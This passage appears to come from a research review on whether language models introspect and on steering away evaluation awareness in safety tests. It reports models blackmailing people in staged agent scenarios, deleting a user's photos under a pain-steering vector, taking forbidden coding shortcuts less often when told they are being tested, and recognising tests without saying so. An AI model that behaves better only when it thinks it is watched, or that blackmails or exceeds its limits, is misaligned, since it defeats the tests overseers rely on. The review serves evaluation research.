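For these models, the results favor a general sensitivity to irregularity, but they do not show that the models lack introspection. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model could monitor the content of its states without knowing where they came from. Success would not have settled the question either. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain length could detect edits reliably without representing its own thoughts.

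Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as introspection. Lindsey requires a report to be accurate, to depend on the internal state it describes, to be produced by an internal route, and to come from a representation of that state. The experiments give some evidence for the first three, but Lindsey concedes that they do not directly demonstrate the fourth, which Singh and colleagues consider essential to introspection in the strong sense.

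They also reexamined experiments in which models learn to predict labels computed from their own activations. Classifiers given only the input did about as well as the models or better, so success at that task is poor evidence that models consult their internal states.

### Pain states that models do not report

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested whether models can report a state that strongly affects their behavior. The experiments used a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other states. Ferrara added it to three open-weight models and, for two of them, also to a version trained not to deny having feelings. After the models had written an answer with the direction added, Ferrara asked them in a new message whether anything had changed and had them choose between pain, sadness, fear, a nonemotional push and nothing.

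For the first row below, the vector was about 60 percent as long as a typical activation and stayed on during this later question and the report.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the models name the pain? | In at most 1.9% of reports |
| Can a probe tell pain from sadness just before the report? | With 98–100% accuracy |
| Can a model learn to report the state? | On 100% of new tasks after a small amount of extra training |
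| Does the state affect choices? | Qwen2.5-32B deleted a user's photos instead of turning on a lamp in 80–83% of trials, compared with 16–29% under the sadness direction |

The trained models serve as a positive control because their later layers can turn the injected state into a correct report. Ferrara also accounted for what the models could learn from their own altered text. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, restoring the injected state almost never produced a correct report when the text alone didn't.

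Comparing self-reports with judgments about someone else's text was just as informative. At a dose of 1.5, Llama named pain in 37.8 percent of reports about itself and, under the same edit, in 38.3 percent of judgments about a neutral passage by someone else. If Ferrara had asked only about the model's own state, the self-reports could have looked like introspection.

But "pain" may not be the right name for the direction. When Ferrara steered Llama along it and asked the model to continue sentences ending in "I feel:", none of the completions mentioned physical pain, but many contained words like "guilty" and "worthless". A model that failed to choose "pain" might therefore still have noticed a change. A wrong label can't explain the results for the unmodified Qwen2.5-32B, which said in all 17,640 of its reports in the main experiment that nothing had changed.

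Injected sadness and fear had some effect on the models' self-reports. In six of 20 comparisons, models attributed the injected emotion to themselves more often than to the neutral passage, by 2 to 30 points, although in two comparisons the difference for sadness was reversed. Overall, the results favor the view that these models can carry and act on a state without reporting it. They also agree with Kulveit's finding that a model's denial is poor evidence that the information is absent.

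Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran existing experiments on many models and calls the overall results "fairly messy". Shiller concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection and generally weaken the case for it. The strongest candidates for introspection are proprietary models that outsiders cannot test directly. Even if Claude reliably detects injected concepts at some settings, that would not establish that it can report states that arise on their own, since nobody injected concepts during its training. The experiment with disowned words comes closer to testing whether it can.

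### Suppressing signs of a test

Detecting injections also matters for safety tests that use steering, because researchers usually assume that the model won't detect it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that seven models learned to detect steering after fine-tuning, and that the best detected 95.5 percent of injections of new concepts.

One reason to steer a model during a test is to make it treat the situation as real. In a common test, a model acting as an agent has an opportunity to blackmail someone. If it recognizes that the situation is staged, it may refrain for that reason alone. Anthropic has tried to measure this effect and published results in system cards, the reports that accompany its models.

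*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that during post-training, the model became more aware of evaluations and features related to evaluations became more active. Anthropic then steered the model along those features and along differences between paired statements, such as ones describing a scenario as real or fictional, which made the model less likely to say it was being tested.

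A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it has stopped recognizing the test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. They applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model represented the situation as a test without saying so.

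*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage, apparently from the Opus 4.6 system card, on how steering changed the model's rate of misbehavior. Under one steering vector, the model misbehaved more often than unsteered Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less often than unsteered Sonnet 4.5. Other vectors and random controls had much smaller effects. The comparison with older models is hard to interpret because Anthropic used their unsteered rates, and those models may also have behaved better than usual in the test.

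There is better evidence that steering can work in a model that researchers trained to behave differently in tests. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints, which are optional annotations, to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. A steering vector made the model behave in an evaluation as it did in deployment. The researchers could check this result directly because they knew how the model should behave in deployment, whereas there is no known correct behavior to check against for blackmail in Claude.

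### A vector for bookshelves

The Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Opus 4.6 method on GLM-5, an open-weight model. Smith describes the results in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post that gives no exact rates. The team applied vectors at all layers at once in the blackmail test and checked that the model could still do mathematics and use tools.

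One control vector was the difference between activations for "She placed the book on the top shelf" and the same sentence with "bottom". It changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. The model usually resorted to blackmail when steered toward "bottom", but when steered toward "top" it did not blackmail anyone and often said that it was in an evaluation.

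This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding that random controls had little effect, because a difference between two real sentences may influence later layers more than a random direction does. But it means that a large effect on blackmail isn't enough to show that a vector works by removing evaluation awareness.

Awareness may still matter despite this result. The book vector changed both how often the model mentioned a test and how often it chose blackmail. It may have changed the blackmail rate by changing awareness, in which case awareness would matter but the evaluation vector would not be uniquely suited to controlling it. Alternatively, both changes may come from something else, such as how realistic or serious the situation seems. According to Smith, the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real differences between behavior in tests and elsewhere,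 but wants more evidence.

Stronger steering did not always have a larger effect. A vector could also make the model mention the test less often and, in the runs where it didn't mention the test, make blackmail less likely. The invented figures below show how the overall blackmail rate can hide such changes, assuming that the model never blackmails anyone after mentioning a test.

| | Mentions a test | Blackmail when it doesn't mention a test | Blackmail overall |
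|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| With steering | 20% | 25% | 20% |

Steering made the model mention the test much less often, and it also made the model less likely to blackmail someone when it didn't mention the test. A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that steering had no effect.

Evaluation awareness may not be a single variable. In Qwen3-32B, *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes reasoning that the user is testing the model's abilities from reasoning that the user is testing its limits. Compliance with requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher with the first kind of reasoning. Suppressing both kinds could therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on which was more common. This may be one reason why the effects of steering test awareness varied in size and direction between models and tasks in *Linear Control of Test Awareness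 Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025). The UK team also tried vectors meant to change the apparent purpose of a test. Its preliminary results suggest that these vectors work at least as well as those meant to hide the test.

### The newest Claude models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. For its system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of behavioral tests, and another model scored them. The scores indicated that awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

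cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, either in size or in direction. The 43 percent figure is also weak evidence of influence, because it relies on a judge connecting internal readouts to the model's choices and not on a comparison with what the model would have done otherwise.

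peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, made such a comparison by changing the prompt instead of the activations. In one programming environment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs. After peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. In Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

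Changing the prompt avoids the problem of unnatural activations, and the large drop suggests that explicit information about a test affects Fable 5.2's behavior. But the added sentence might work as a reminder to behave well. A control sentence with such a reminder but no mention of a test could help separate the two explanations. The experiment, which peralice calls tentative, also measures the effect of adding information about a test, whereas a safety evaluator usually wants to know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

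### Whether a safety test needs the mechanism

A safety team doesn't always need to know what a vector represents or why an edit works. It may only want to find out whether a modest disturbance can make a model blackmail someone. The book vector is as useful for this as the evaluation vector, because either can expose the behavior. A model that behaves well under dozens of different edits has passed a harder test than one that behaves well only when unedited.

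The pragmatic argument is weaker when a developer uses steering to predict how the model will behave in real use. The developer then needs to know how often the same model would misbehave in the same situation if it didn't treat the situation as a test. The rate under steering measures this only if steering removes the model's awareness of being tested and changes nothing else that affects its decision. If a vector about bookshelves has a similar effect on blackmail, that assumption needs separate support.

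The steered rate can be too high or too low, so it isn't necessarily a cautious estimate, even though it is usually higher than the unsteered rate. The edit itself may encourage blackmail, for instance through a hidden pathway, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate would be too low if the model still recognizes the test without saying so, or if the vector also discourages blackmail for an unrelated reason.

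A good record of past predictions could justify relying on a prediction even if the mechanism is unknown. The model trained to use type hints suggests how researchers might build such a record. They could find harmless habits that differ between a model's test runs and its real use, choose a steering vector using some of those habits, and check whether it makes the others match real use too. If the bookshelf vector did equally well, it would be equally useful for predicting those habits. Success with harmless habits would still be only indirect evidence about blackmail, which developers can seldom observe in real use.
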